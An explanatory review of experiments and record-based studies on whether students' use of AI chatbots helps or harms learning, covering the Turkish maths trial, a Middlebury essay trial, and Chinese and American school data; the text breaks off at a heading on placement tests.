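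Teachers see the same students every day, but they see less of what happens on each screen. Education Week (2025) interviewed two teachers at High Tech Los Angeles, a school that uses projects partly to limit reliance on AI. Bianca Batti, who teaches English, said that students who care about a project "don't need to or want to use AI", and that making them care is largely her job. Her view fits Microsoft's report that university designers often preferred to work without AI when a task interested them. But her reasoning could be partly circular, since a teacher may well judge which students care by who does the work themselves. Her colleague Ellese Jaddou, who teaches chemistry, has seen students use AI as a "supplement to Google" and sometimes copy homework answers directly from ChatGPT.

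## Experiments that gave students a chatbot and then took it away

When a student copies a chemistry answer from ChatGPT, the teacher can guess that the student learned little but can't know what the student would have learned alone. Researchers can estimate this by letting some students practise with a chatbot and then testing everyone without one. The results so far conflict. High-school students in Turkey did worse after practising with a plain chatbot, while undergraduates in the United States did better and were still ahead a week later.

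### The Turkish maths trial

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment in maths lessons at a large Turkish high school. The four 90-minute sessions involved nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 and together covered about 15% of the term's maths. The study appeared in 2024 as a working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

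In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already covered, such as combinatorics, and solved an example or two on the board. Students then worked through practice problems before closing their books and laptops and taking an exam. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so a student who had understood the practice had a good chance in the exam. Scores on both the practice problems and the exam counted towards final grades.

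The school had filled its classes at random, except for honours classes, which the researchers left out of the main analysis. They assigned each class to one of three groups, which differed only in the practice period. The control group practised with course notes and the textbook. The other two groups also had a laptop with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A teacher and a member of staff made sure that nobody opened anything else.

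The two chatbots looked the same but had different instructions. The researchers told GPT Base to act as a tutor and follow the student's instructions carefully, so a student who asked for the answer usually got it. They told GPT Tutor never to give the full solution, but to ask what the student had tried and then give only as much help as the student needed to continue.

Teachers at the school also wrote notes on every problem for GPT Tutor. In one problem, students had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The teachers gave the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, with the steps to reach it, and warned that some students would take the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3. GPT Base had the problem but not the solution.

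| Group | Practice score out of 100, with help | Exam score out of 100, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The scores for the two chatbot groups allow for differences in students' earlier grades, their teachers and who marked the papers. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% less than the control group, which is 5.4 points out of 100. Exam scores in the control group had an SD of 27.7 points, so the effect is easy to convert:

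effect = −5.4 / 27.7 ≈ −0.19 SD

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 1 point to about 10. Before the trial, the researchers had planned a simpler comparison that does not adjust for earlier grades. It gives a loss of 3.5 points, or 11%.

Students who practised with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group during practice, but their exam scores were not detectably better or worse. A teacher who saw only the practice sheets would have concluded that GPT Tutor was very effective.

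### What the students typed

The researchers classified each student's first message about each problem. In the first session, 38% of first messages to GPT Base just pasted in the question, 29% asked for the answer, and only 8% asked for help solving the problem. By the fourth session, 36% asked for the answer, so taking three exams without the chatbot had not led students to use it differently.

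Students used GPT Tutor differently, perhaps because it didn't give them the answer when they asked for it. In the fourth session, the most common first message was an attempted answer for the chatbot to check (24%). Another 22% were standard requests for help working out how to solve the problem. Students also sent GPT Tutor more messages and spent 13% more time with it.

GPT Base was often wrong. Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right 51% of the time. It used faulty reasoning in 42% of its replies and made arithmetic errors in 8%. High-school students know arithmetic fairly well, so if they had been reading the solutions, they should have caught more of the arithmetic errors than of the reasoning errors. But both kinds lowered practice scores by similar amounts, which suggests that students were copying without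 checking.

Those errors could also have caused the exam result, if students learned wrong methods from the chatbot. Bastani and colleagues think this was a minor factor, because students did not do significantly worse on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning. Their estimates can be turned into a rough breakdown of the loss, in points:

−3.5 − (2.9 × 0.42) − (9.9 × 0.08) ≈ −5.5

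The first number is the estimated loss if GPT Base had made no mistakes. The others are the extra losses from faulty reasoning and faulty arithmetic, each multiplied by how often GPT Base made that kind of error. By this estimate, nearly two-thirds of the harm would remain if the chatbot were perfectly accurate. But all three estimates are uncertain, and the 3.5 points could be due to chance, so wrong answers may have mattered more than the researchers conclude.

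Current chatbots rarely fail at school maths, so the most relevant results come from the problems that GPT-4 always solved. On those problems, GPT Base raised practice scores by an estimated 36 points, about as much as GPT Tutor did. Students who copy from today's chatbots would therefore hand in much better practice work than the Turkish students did. They might also learn slightly more, because they would copy correct methods, but the exam results give no reason to expect them to learn more than the control group.

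### What the students believed

After each exam, the researchers asked students how much they had learned and how well they had done. Those who had practised with GPT Base scored worse than the control group but didn't notice. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better, although they hadn't. Both groups also said they would give up more exam time for the chatbot's help than the control group would, by over two minutes for GPT Base and 3.7 minutes for GPT Tutor. This fits the research on fluent explanations. A school therefore can't find out whether a chatbot helps by asking the students who use it.

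Both chatbots narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students during practice, but the gap returned in the exam. In the 2024 working paper, students with below-average grades who used GPT Base lost about 4 points in the exam and those with above-average grades lost about 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper therefore doesn't support some accounts of the trial in which the weakest students lost the most.

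The trial was also limited to one school, where 77% of the students had two parents with degrees and 62% had a private tutor, so many could get help with what they hadn't understood. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor held back answers and had the teachers' notes. The trial can't show which of these differences protected students, or whether both did.

### When people lose a tool they had got used to

In the Turkish experiment, students knew they would take the exam without the chatbot. Guilherme Lichand, an education researcher at Stanford, studied what happens when students lose AI after getting used to it. In *AI challenges core assumptions in education*, Lynch (2026) reports on his talk about an experiment in Brazil, where middle-school students did creativity tasks with or without an AI assistant. The assistant gave only some of the help students requested, so a student who asked for ten words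 got three.

Students with AI did better while they had it, but their advantage disappeared when Lichand removed it partway through the test. In a follow-up task, students who had never had AI did best. Those who kept it, or got it for the first time, did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who had lost it did much worse, with a deficit four times as large as their original advantage.

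"Four times" means little without the size of the original advantage, which Lynch does not give. If the assistant first raised scores by 0.05 SD, the later loss was 0.2 SD, about the same as in Turkey. If it first raised them by 0.2 SD, the loss was 0.8 SD, which would be enormous. Lynch does not give the number of students either, so it's hard to say how far to trust the result.

Lichand also found that the students who lost access to AI had less fun and came to believe that AI was more creative than they were. They may have been as able to come up with ideas as before but less willing to try. That would still be a problem in a classroom, but the reluctance might pass in a week or two, whereas a student who never learned to find the slope of a line still won't know how when their motivation returns.

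An earlier creativity experiment had a milder result. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) compared students who worked with ChatGPT with students who didn't, following 61 university students through seven days in the laboratory and a survey a month later. Students lost the creativity boost when they lost the tool, but their ideas continued to resemble one another ("creativity reverts and homogeneity persists", in the words of the full title). Their creativity returned to normal, whereas Lichand reports a fall below normal. The two experiments differ in participants' age, task and length, so it's too early to call either result typical.

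The most direct evidence on willingness to try comes from Liu (2026), *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. Its conclusions are about people in general, not schoolchildren. In the first trial, 354 participants worked on fraction problems, some with help from GPT-5 that was then removed without warning. Across the trials, which also covered reading comprehension, people did better work while they had AI, but once it was gone they did worse and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that using AI leads people to expect immediate answers, so they get less practice at working through something difficult.

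If the participants already knew how to handle fractions, briefly using an assistant can't have removed the skill. They more likely tried less hard, perhaps partly because they were annoyed at losing help in the middle of a task. Liu's experiments are therefore better evidence about persistence than about learning. If children react the same way, though, the effect on their learning could be serious over time, because students who give up on problems sooner get less practice.

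*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which other adults did a task with or without AI and then answered follow-up questions without it. Those who had used AI did no worse than those who hadn't, and among less educated participants they did modestly better. The paper stresses that this measures performance shortly afterwards, not lasting skill. Even so, it shows that taking AI away does not always leave people worse off than if they had never had it.

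### A university trial in which the gains lasted a week

The strongest evidence against the Turkish result comes from undergraduates. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) recruited 211 students at Middlebury, a selective American college, in spring 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI. Those students had a ChatGPT account open on their computer, while the others had Google, Wikipedia and the library's website. Everyone had the same short introductory reading.

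Immediately afterwards, all the students answered five multiple-choice questions without any help. About a week later, 204 of them came back, answered ten new questions and wrote another essay on the same topic, again without help.

On the first test, students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and those who could use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher (0.27 standard deviations). A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead. In an October 2026 revision, Contractor and Reyes report a first gain of 7.2 points and a smaller one a week later. These averages include everyone who could use AI, even the roughly one third who chose not to, so the gain for those who used it was probably larger.

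The gains are less impressive when counted in questions. On a five-question test, 6.7 points is a third of a question, and on a ten-question test, 5.1 points is half a question. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the first about three times in a hundred. AI access also led more students to break the rules during the first test, though the researchers estimate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

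The essays help to separate the students' own ability from ChatGPT's because everyone wrote the second one alone. Students who could use AI for the first essay did only slightly better overall than the other group. On the second, they did better on style, clarity and relevance to the question, although Walker and colleagues note that overall quality did not improve.

Contractor and Reyes then read the ChatGPT logs and classed 49% of the AI users as working with the chatbot, mainly by asking it to explain things, and 32% as having it do the work for them, mainly by drafting the essay. The first group still had their test gains a week later. The second group wrote better essays while they had AI, but that advantage was gone by the second session.

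This finding is weaker evidence than the main comparison, although it seems to explain the Turkish result. Students chose for themselves whether to ask for explanations or drafts. Those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in gene editing, and interested students remember more. The groups were also small, with perhaps 35 students asking for explanations and 25 for drafts. Walker and colleagues rightly call the analysis exploratory.

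### Why the results might differ

Students used the chatbot differently in the two trials. Most first messages to GPT Base asked for an answer or pasted in the question, while at Middlebury 57% of the students who were allowed AI had it explain a concept and 31% had it draft text. Grading doesn't clearly explain this difference, because students in both trials had a reason to hand in good work. The Turkish students' practice work counted towards their grades, and the Middlebury students earned tickets for a cash lottery for correct answers and for the quality of their essays.

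The tasks may explain more. Students are given maths problems to practise solving them, so they lose that practice when a chatbot does the solving. At Middlebury, students who had ChatGPT draft part of the essay still had to do the reading, which was what the test covered. Students who could use AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information. They got less writing practice but learned more about carbon capture. That helped them on a multiple-choice test about carbon capture, but might not have helped on a test of whether they could plan an argument.

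The fixed session mattered too. AI did not change how long the Middlebury students spent learning, because they were in a laboratory with little else to do. In an experiment that Walker and colleagues summarise, 85 business undergraduates in Brazil prepared a presentation about AI in their own time. Those with ChatGPT reported spending 3.2 hours on it, little more than half the 5.8 hours reported by those using traditional resources. The ChatGPT group scored lower in a surprise test 45 days later. Students have good reason to welcome an extra 2.6 hours for other things, but they also spend that much less time studying.

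Age could matter, but it is hard to separate from ability and from what the comparison group did. The Middlebury students averaged 1386 on the SAT, an American college admissions test, and the stronger students tended to gain more from AI. In another experiment on Walker and colleagues' list, 179 undergraduates, mostly engineers, studied machine learning for three days. ChatGPT raised their scores, and students who were better at prompting it and checking its replies gained more. Many 15-year-olds would struggle to check those replies.

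The reading experiment with passages on apartheid and the Cuban missile crisis used a task closer to the one at Middlebury, but its students were only 14 and 15. Students who only used a chatbot understood and remembered less than those who took notes, with or without the chatbot. They still preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. These results could mean that younger students get less from a chatbot. They could equally mean that taking notes is a good way to study, since the Middlebury students without AI were not told to take any.

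Younger students can learn from some AI software. In a small experiment with 58 American high-school students, those who used an AI platform with quizzes and feedback learned more neuroscience than those who used a digital textbook, and they were still ahead three to seven days later. The platform was not an ordinary chatbot, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when students are free to ask for the answer.

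The task and how students used AI seem to explain the results better than age alone. Students did worse when the chatbot did the work that the test later required of them, and better when it explained the material or freed time to study it. A trial could check this by giving high-school students the same lesson and an ordinary chatbot, and randomly assigning some of them to ask it only for explanations. Until someone runs such a trial with school students, this explanation is only plausible, because the existing experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

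### How far to trust the pool of studies

These trials belong to a large and mostly weak literature. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, searched a Stanford database for studies that can establish cause and effect. A language model screened the papers, and researchers then checked the most promising ones by hand. In November 2026, Walker and colleagues added the papers published up to the end of June.

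| | March 2026 review | November 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the database | 818 | 1,686 |
| Strong evidence of cause and effect | 20 | 52 |
| Of these, on AI for students | 14 | 42 |
| Of these, in American schools | 0 | 5 |

The often-quoted figure of 20 studies is already out of date, but the share is still only about 3%. The reviewers may have missed some good work, because their database draws mostly on papers posted online before peer review, and the language model could have rejected a sound study before any person saw it.

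A paper can also pass this check without measuring learning. In one of the original 14 student studies, 65 trainee teachers in Germany talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated how well it supported their thinking. Other studies measured how much students revised an essay or how demanding students found a physics problem. These are legitimate questions that random assignment can answer, but the answers don't show whether students know more afterwards.

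Fesler and colleagues discuss just four papers in which students studied with AI and then took a test without it. In one, AI feedback on practice essays raised Brazilian high-school students' scores in an important writing exam. In another, a chatbot and automatic feedback made no difference to American college students' maths exam scores. The third is the Turkish trial. The fourth covers several studies of programming, which found no effect in the laboratory and worse learning in a real course. The four papers are too different to produce a reliable average.

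Contractor and Reyes do average a somewhat larger set, combining their own results with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments, and find a gain of 0.18 SD. They add that the losses often come from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, and the gains from designs in which it acts as a coach. If so, the average describes neither situation, and a school that lets students ask for answers can expect different results from one whose teachers guide every session.

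They also compare their gain of 0.27 SD with the median effect of 0.10 SD in 747 trials of educational programmes, and estimate that a school would have to spend about $8,600 more per student over four years to achieve as much. This comparison is much too generous, because a short test straight after a lesson on the same topic produces large gains. Their test had five questions on the one topic that students had just studied for half an hour. Students without AI gained 1.02 SD on the same scale, but half an hour of reading about blockchain is not worth ten times as much as a typical educational programme. It is fairer to compare the 0.27 SD with that 1.02 SD, which means that AI added about a quarter to what students learned in the session.

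### What happens if the AI stays on during the test

The Turkish trial shows how much depends on taking the chatbot away, because students solved similar problems with it and without it. Suppose the researchers had tested students only while the chatbot was on. GPT Base raised practice scores by 13.7 points, and practice scores in the control group had an SD of 28.7 points:

effect with AI on = 13.7 / 28.7 ≈ +0.48 SD

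effect with AI off ≈ −0.19 SD

GPT Tutor's effect on the same students' maths performance was about +1.26 SD when they could use it and almost exactly zero when they could not. If they had been tested only with the chatbot, the results would have looked like a success.

Meta-analyses can turn this into a misleading average. Imagine a pool of equally large studies, each with the same result as GPT Base, in which a share *p* of the researchers left the AI on during the test:

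average effect = 0.48*p* − 0.19(1 − *p*)

If the AI were switched off in every study, the average would be −0.19 SD, and if it were left on in half of them, the average would be about +0.15 SD. The average turns positive once the AI is left on in more than about 28% of the studies, even though students learned less in every one. Adding more studies of the same kind would make the average look more precise but wouldn't make it more correct.

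Yan and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis of 69 experiments, many of which don't report whether students could use ChatGPT during the test. The share that allowed it could be anywhere from 18% to 82%. Reviewers also classify one economics exam in Germany differently. Fesler and colleagues list it among the results that students achieved with access to AI, while Contractor and Reyes include its gain of 0.34 SD in their average for learning. If students did have the chatbot during that exam, the gain should be grouped with the practice scores from Turkey, which also measure performance with AI help.

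*The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) reports that a prominent meta-analysis claiming massive learning gains from AI had 400,000 views before it was retracted. Riley gives neither its title nor the reasons for the retraction, so the retraction is not evidence against the 69-experiment analysis, and it can't be attributed to testing students while they could still use AI. It is a reason to be careful with large gains quoted without a source, since many people who saw the paper will not have heard that it was retracted.

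### What short experiments cannot show

Each exam in the Turkish experiment came minutes after the practice and covered only that day's topic, so the four exams can't show whether students later caught up or fell further behind. A student who did badly might have caught up the following week with a textbook or a private tutor. The gap might also have grown, because maths topics build on one another, and a student who never grasped slopes will struggle when the class reaches calculus.

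The gains are just as hard to project. A test after a week measures memory better than a test after five minutes, but schools want students to remember things for years, and Walker and colleagues find no evidence yet on whether AI tools can produce long-term gains. Contractor and Reyes themselves warn in an early draft that an improvement on one task doesn't show that learning would improve if AI use became widespread.

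Experimenters also decide things that students decide for themselves at home. In Turkey, students practiced during part of a lesson while two adults supervised, so copying every answer gained a student little free time. A student alone at home can finish in five minutes and do something else. The students with GPT Tutor also couldn't switch to a plain chatbot, which they could have done at home.

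A short trial also cannot measure what months of using chatbots do to study habits. More than 80% of Middlebury's students were already using AI when the experiment began, so Contractor and Reyes compared regular users who had it for 35 minutes with others who did not. If two years of ChatGPT had already made these students quicker to give up on a difficult text, both groups would have been affected, and the comparison could not have revealed it.

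## School records before and after students began using AI

Two large studies from mid-2026 use records covering much longer periods than the experiments did, one from a county in central China and the other from an American maths platform. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so both studies use a method called difference-in-differences to estimate what would have happened without AI.

### How difference-in-differences works

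Suppose some students in a school start using a chatbot in January and the others never do. These scores are invented:

| | December exam | June exam | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started in January | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| Never started | 68 | 71 | +3 |

A teacher who compared only the June scores would put the effect at −5 points, overlooking that the chatbot users started 2 points ahead. One who looked only at the users would put it at −4, overlooking that everyone else improved, perhaps because the June exam was easier. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

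effect = (66 − 70) − (71 − 68) = −7 points

This removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as ability, and anything that affects both equally, such as an easy exam. But it assumes that the users would also have gained 3 points without the chatbot, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. The assumption is easier to believe if the two groups' scores moved together before January, but this can't rule out that something else happened to the users in January.

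### Nine schools in one county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) studied a county of more than a million people with a GDP per person of just under $6,000. In late June 2025, the local education bureau surveyed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools, about 90% of the county's secondary students. The survey asked when they had first used generative AI. Teachers told students to look up the registration date in their apps before answering, but nobody checked whether they did.

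About 80% of the students had started using AI by then, up from almost none in 2022, and adoption sped up after September 2024. They mostly used general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

The bureau also supplied marks from monthly closed-book exams in seven to nine subjects and from weekly homework for 18,345 of the students. Students collect and submit homework on a digital platform, so the researchers could measure the time between the two. The exam records span 30 months only for students in grades 9 and 12, about a third of the total, because the others had been at their current school for a shorter time and the researchers had no marks from earlier schools.

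The researchers compared the change in each AI user's scores since the month before the student started using AI with the change among students who never started. They set the average score of students not yet using AI at 100, so a 20% fall means a fall of 20 points on that scale.

### Better homework and worse exams

Six to ten months after students began using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and their monthly exam scores 20% lower than they would otherwise have been. Their time per assignment had dropped from 64 minutes to about 45. The exam loss grew for about six months and then levelled off. It averaged 13% over all the months since students started.

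Homework also became a misleading guide to what students knew. Students who didn't use AI did better in exams if they had better homework scores, but among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with higher scores did worse. The higher scorers also finished faster, with users who scored 100 on their homework taking an average of 62 minutes and those who scored 120 taking 43.

Students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Strömberg and colleagues therefore classed AI users who took less than 50 minutes as outsourcing their homework, and those who took less than 45 minutes as outsourcing it fully. By this measure, 58% of AI users were outsourcing. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% were outsourcing and 50% were outsourcing fully.

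Nobody watched these students work or read their chats, so the outsourcing is an inference. It is a good inference because students who had used a chatbot to understand the material faster should have done well in the exams. The fast group's homework scores also roughly matched what chatbots achieve on similar questions. Early in the study, leading Chinese models could already answer about 90% of ordinary school questions correctly.

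The 50% figure for students who had fully outsourced their homework applies only to those who had used AI for more than five months. The share of all students must have been below 40%, since a fifth never used AI and many others had only just started. When Riley's essay on the study first appeared, as *the 50 percent problem* (2026), it incorrectly stated that half of all students had fully outsourced their homework.

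### The average loss in entrance exams

In China, the Zhongkao at the end of grade 9 determines which high school students can attend, and the Gaokao at the end of grade 12 determines university admission. Outside experts write and mark both exams. They cover several years of material, and even students who don't revise for monthly exams have a strong reason to try.

| Exam in June 2025 | Average effect for all AI users | Effect for those who started at least two years earlier |
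|---|---|---|
| Zhongkao | −7% | −24% |
| Monthly exam, grade 9 | −14% | −21% |
| Gaokao | −7% | −18% |
| Monthly exam, grade 12 | −11% | −14% |

The 24% and 18% figures apply only to the earliest users, but summaries of the study tend to quote them. Riley, for example, gives them as the fall in overall student performance by June 2025. The average AI user lost about 7%. Because 78% of the students who sat these exams were AI users, the implied loss across all students was between 5% and 6%.

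The gap between the two columns makes sense because a student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of the material for the Gaokao without it, whereas the monthly exams covered recent lessons. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that short studies underestimate the long-run harm. That may be right, but the two-year figures come from a small and unusual group of students who had started by June 2023, when few of their classmates used AI and Doubao had not yet launched. They may have differed from the students who downloaded DeepSeek in early 2025 along with many others.

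The losses grew slowly, which may help explain why schools didn't react sooner. By the study's estimates, AI lowered the county's average monthly exam score by only 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024, and by 9.9% by June 2025. Teachers also tend to see a student's marks in one subject, where a fall of 20% is fairly common even among students without AI, occurring in about 4% of monthly observations.

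### Why 1.4 standard deviations looks so large

The 20% fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 SD, which is very large by the standards of education research. If scores follow a bell curve and other students' scores stay the same, a fall that size would take a student from the middle of a class of 55 to about fifth from the bottom.

Part of the reason is that the researchers averaged each student's scores across subjects. A student who is strong in maths and weak in English ends up near the middle, so averages are less spread out than scores in any one subject. On the study's scale, maths scores had an SD of 26.2 points, while students' averages across subjects had an SD of only 14.7. The same kind of loss therefore looks much bigger when researchers measure it against the averages:

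all subjects together = 20 / 14.7 ≈ 1.4 SD

maths alone = 22 / 26.2 ≈ 0.84 SD

Most other studies test a single subject, so it is fairer to compare their results with the figure for maths. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* instead compares the 1.4 SD loss with a gain of 0.31 SD from AI tutoring in Nigeria. That gain is less than a quarter of the 1.4 SD loss, but more than a third of the loss in maths.

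Percentages have a similar problem. Strömberg and colleagues describe the 20% loss they found in China as close to the 17% loss in the Turkish trial. But the Turkish students had low scores that varied widely, so their loss was only 0.19 standard deviations. Measured in standard deviations, the loss in China was several times larger, even after allowing for the averaging.

### Which students and subjects lost most

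All of these estimates are for monthly exams, six to ten months after students started using AI:

| | Smaller loss | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chinese −9%, English −17% | Maths and sciences −22%, social sciences −27% |
| School level | Upper secondary −17% | Lower secondary −24% |
| Sex | Girls −18.4% | Boys −21.6% |
| Earlier exam scores | Bottom third −16% | Top third −24% |
| Reported AI use per week | Up to one hour −5% | Five hours or more −30% |

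The losses were largest in politics and geography, even though students used AI most in maths (66%) and English (55%), and only 30% to 40% reported using it in any other subject. If the geography losses came only from students who used AI for geography, those students' scores would have had to fall by more than half of the average score to bring the result for all AI users down so far. More likely, some students didn't report every subject they used AI for, or using AI for some homework made them study less in general.

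Teachers told the researchers that older students had more supervised work and used AI less freely, which could explain why they lost less. Boys reported using AI for more hours, and this accounts for most of the gap between boys and girls.

Stronger students lost more, contrary to the expectation that those who know least have the most to lose from AI. Part of the gap arises because the researchers express every loss as a percentage of the same overall average. For example, a student who falls 24 points from 110 loses 22% of their own score, while one who falls 16 points from 90 loses 18%, so the gap is smaller when measured against each student's own score. Stronger students may also have been learning more from their homework before they stopped doing it.

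Losses were larger among students who used AI for more hours, which looks like a dose response. This is consistent with AI causing the losses, but students chose their own hours, and those who had already lost interest in school may have handed more of their work to a chatbot.

The loss also shrank over time. Students who had used AI for exactly five months scored about 25% lower in early 2023 and about 16% lower in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues found that the loss shrank similarly when they followed one group of early users throughout, so differences between earlier and newer users can't fully explain the trend. They suggest that students or teachers were adapting. *The 50 percent problem* warns against expecting the trend to continue, since companies now market AI agents to students, and these agents can complete tasks for them.

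### Did AI cause the losses?

The best evidence that AI use caused the loss comes from the months before students started using it. Future AI users and students who never used AI had almost identical homework scores, homework times and exam scores, with exam scores differing by only about 0.2%. The two groups' scores also moved together for ten months, then separated once the first group started using AI. The groups had similar family backgrounds. Several other methods of calculation also gave a loss of about 20%.

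The starting dates are less reliable, because students had to recall them up to three years later. Scores did not start falling before the reported dates, which suggests that few students gave a date that was too late. Some may have given a date that was too early, perhaps the day they registered rather than the day they began using the app seriously. That would make the losses appear to build up slowly, and could explain part of the six-month build-up without changing the eventual size of the losses.

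Some of the earliest dates are still odd. The early users whom the researchers followed throughout reported starting in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release and ten months before Doubao's. Earlier AI models existed, and some Chinese students got around the national ban to use OpenAI's. But it is surprising that the study's largest losses appear in early 2023, when AI was weaker and harder for these students to get. The early estimates therefore deserve less trust than those from 2024 and 2025, and the apparent shrinking of the loss is also less certain because it depends on them.

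Something else might also have led students to use AI and lowered their scores at the same time. Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the World Bank's Human Capital Project, gives the example of parents who move away for work. Their children often do much worse at school, and a child left without help at home might turn to a chatbot. A difference-in-differences analysis would then attribute to AI the harm caused by the parents' absence.

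Strömberg and colleagues reply that such events would also affect students who didn't use AI, especially in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone used it. Yet they found only five such students whose average exam scores fell by more than 20% over six months. A note to one of their charts gives a slightly different count, four falls of 12 points or more in 212,370 observations, but large falls are extremely rare on either count. Demombynes accepts that other events can't explain the whole result and thinks they probably contributed very little. A smaller setback could still account for a few of the 20 points.

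Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, notes that the study gives little information about the quality of the exams. Teachers write and mark the monthly exams and might have changed them as more of the class used AI. But several times a year, students at different schools sit the same county-wide exams, and AI users' scores on those fell by about 23%. The researchers also found no sign that students without AI did better or worse when more of their classmates used it.

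The evidence from the entrance exams is weaker. Each student sits the Zhongkao and the Gaokao once, so the researchers had no earlier scores on the same exam. They instead used each student's last monthly exam before starting to use AI as the "before" score. They also compared users with non-users, adjusting for earlier marks and family background, and found average losses of 5% to 6%. Students who went on to use AI had done no worse than non-users in the 2022 Zhongkao. This makes it less likely that they were already weaker students, but it doesn't show how their scores would have changed over the next three years without AI.

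The size of the loss is also hard to explain by missed homework alone. Outsourcing saved students 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5% to 6% of their total study time, yet their exam scores fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that practising on homework teaches more than other study, and that students who outsourced weekend homework probably outsourced smaller weekday tasks too. These students may also have understood less in class because they had practised less beforehand. These explanations are plausible but can't be tested with the records.

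AI probably lowered exam scores in this county by a lot. It is unclear whether it lowers them as much elsewhere, because the study covers one county where students already spend more than 40 hours a week on schoolwork. Researchers could learn a good deal by repeating the study with another county's records and with logs of AI use instead of recalled dates.

### Students who spent longer on their homework

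About a fifth of the established AI users still took at least 50 minutes over each assignment. Those who took 50 to 65 minutes had similar exam scores to students without AI who took the same time, and higher homework scores. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that AI reduced how long most users studied but not how much they learned in a given time. Henkel interprets the finding as a sign that these students used AI to help with the work rather than to do it for them.

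The finding is encouraging, but it depends on how students behaved after they started using AI. Suppose two students with the same marks both download Doubao. One does homework with a parent nearby until it is finished, still spends an hour on it, and does well in exams. The other is alone in the evening, spends 25 minutes on homework, and does badly. Comparing only students who spent an hour would make AI look harmless, when the parent's presence may explain why the first student did well.

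The researchers checked whether the AI users who took longer were simply better students, and found that their exam scores had been average before they began using AI. But marks can't show which students had a watchful parent or would resist a shortcut once it became available. Strömberg and colleagues warn that making students spend longer on homework wouldn't necessarily restore their learning. A student told to work for an hour could copy the answers in 15 minutes and watch videos for the rest.

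"Keeping up" also overstates how well the slower AI users did. Before they used AI, students averaged 64 minutes per assignment, and many took longer. *The 50 percent problem* reports, citing Strömberg, that after more than five months of using AI, only four students still spent more than 65 minutes, and none spent 75. So even the slower users mostly worked as fast as the faster students without AI, who tended to have lower exam scores than classmates who took longer. A student who went from 70 minutes to 55 could match others who took 55 and still have learned less than before.

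### Word problems and graphing problems

The American study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), analysed 3.2 million attempts at problems on ALEKS, a maths platform with more than four million students a year. The data ran from 2015 to 2025 and covered courses from grade 5 to college algebra. The study does not rely on students to report their AI use.

The researchers compared two kinds of problem instead of two groups of students. A student can paste a word problem about speeds or mixtures into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds. For a graphing problem, the student has to read a plot and move parts of it with the mouse, which makes a text chatbot much less convenient. If students had started using AI, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen while the time on graphing problems stayed about the same.

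That is what happened among older students. The table shows the change in time spent on word problems relative to graphing problems in the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release:

| Course level | Change in time | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1% | −9% to +7% |
| Middle school | −9% | −15% to −3% |
| High school | −31% | −37% to −25% |
| College algebra | −27% | −34% to −19% |

The high-school figure comes from a fall of about 3.4% a quarter, which adds up over 11 quarters:

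1 − (1 − 0.0335)¹¹ ≈ 31%

According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, the average time older students spent on a word problem fell from about four minutes to less than three after ChatGPT's release. Some students may have taken only seconds while others worked as before. An existing trend can't explain the fall, because before ChatGPT students had been getting slightly slower on word problems relative to graphing problems. ALEKS, the math software the students used, did not add any generative AI of its own to the courses or tests.

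The researchers also checked whether students had simply become faster at word problems. They analysed 12.2 million response times from a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to decide which maths course new students can take. Time spent on word problems fell by 12% relative to graphing problems in unsupervised tests, but didn't change in supervised ones. If students had become quicker readers or better at algebra, they should have been faster in the supervised tests too.

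The age pattern suggests that younger children have fewer chances to use AI alone. It differs from the Chinese results, where students in grades 7 to 9 lost more than older ones, but the two studies measure different things. A 13-year-old in China might use AI for only part of the homework and still lose a lot of marks in an exam, and the American study has no exam results for middle-school or high-school students.

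### What the placement tests showed

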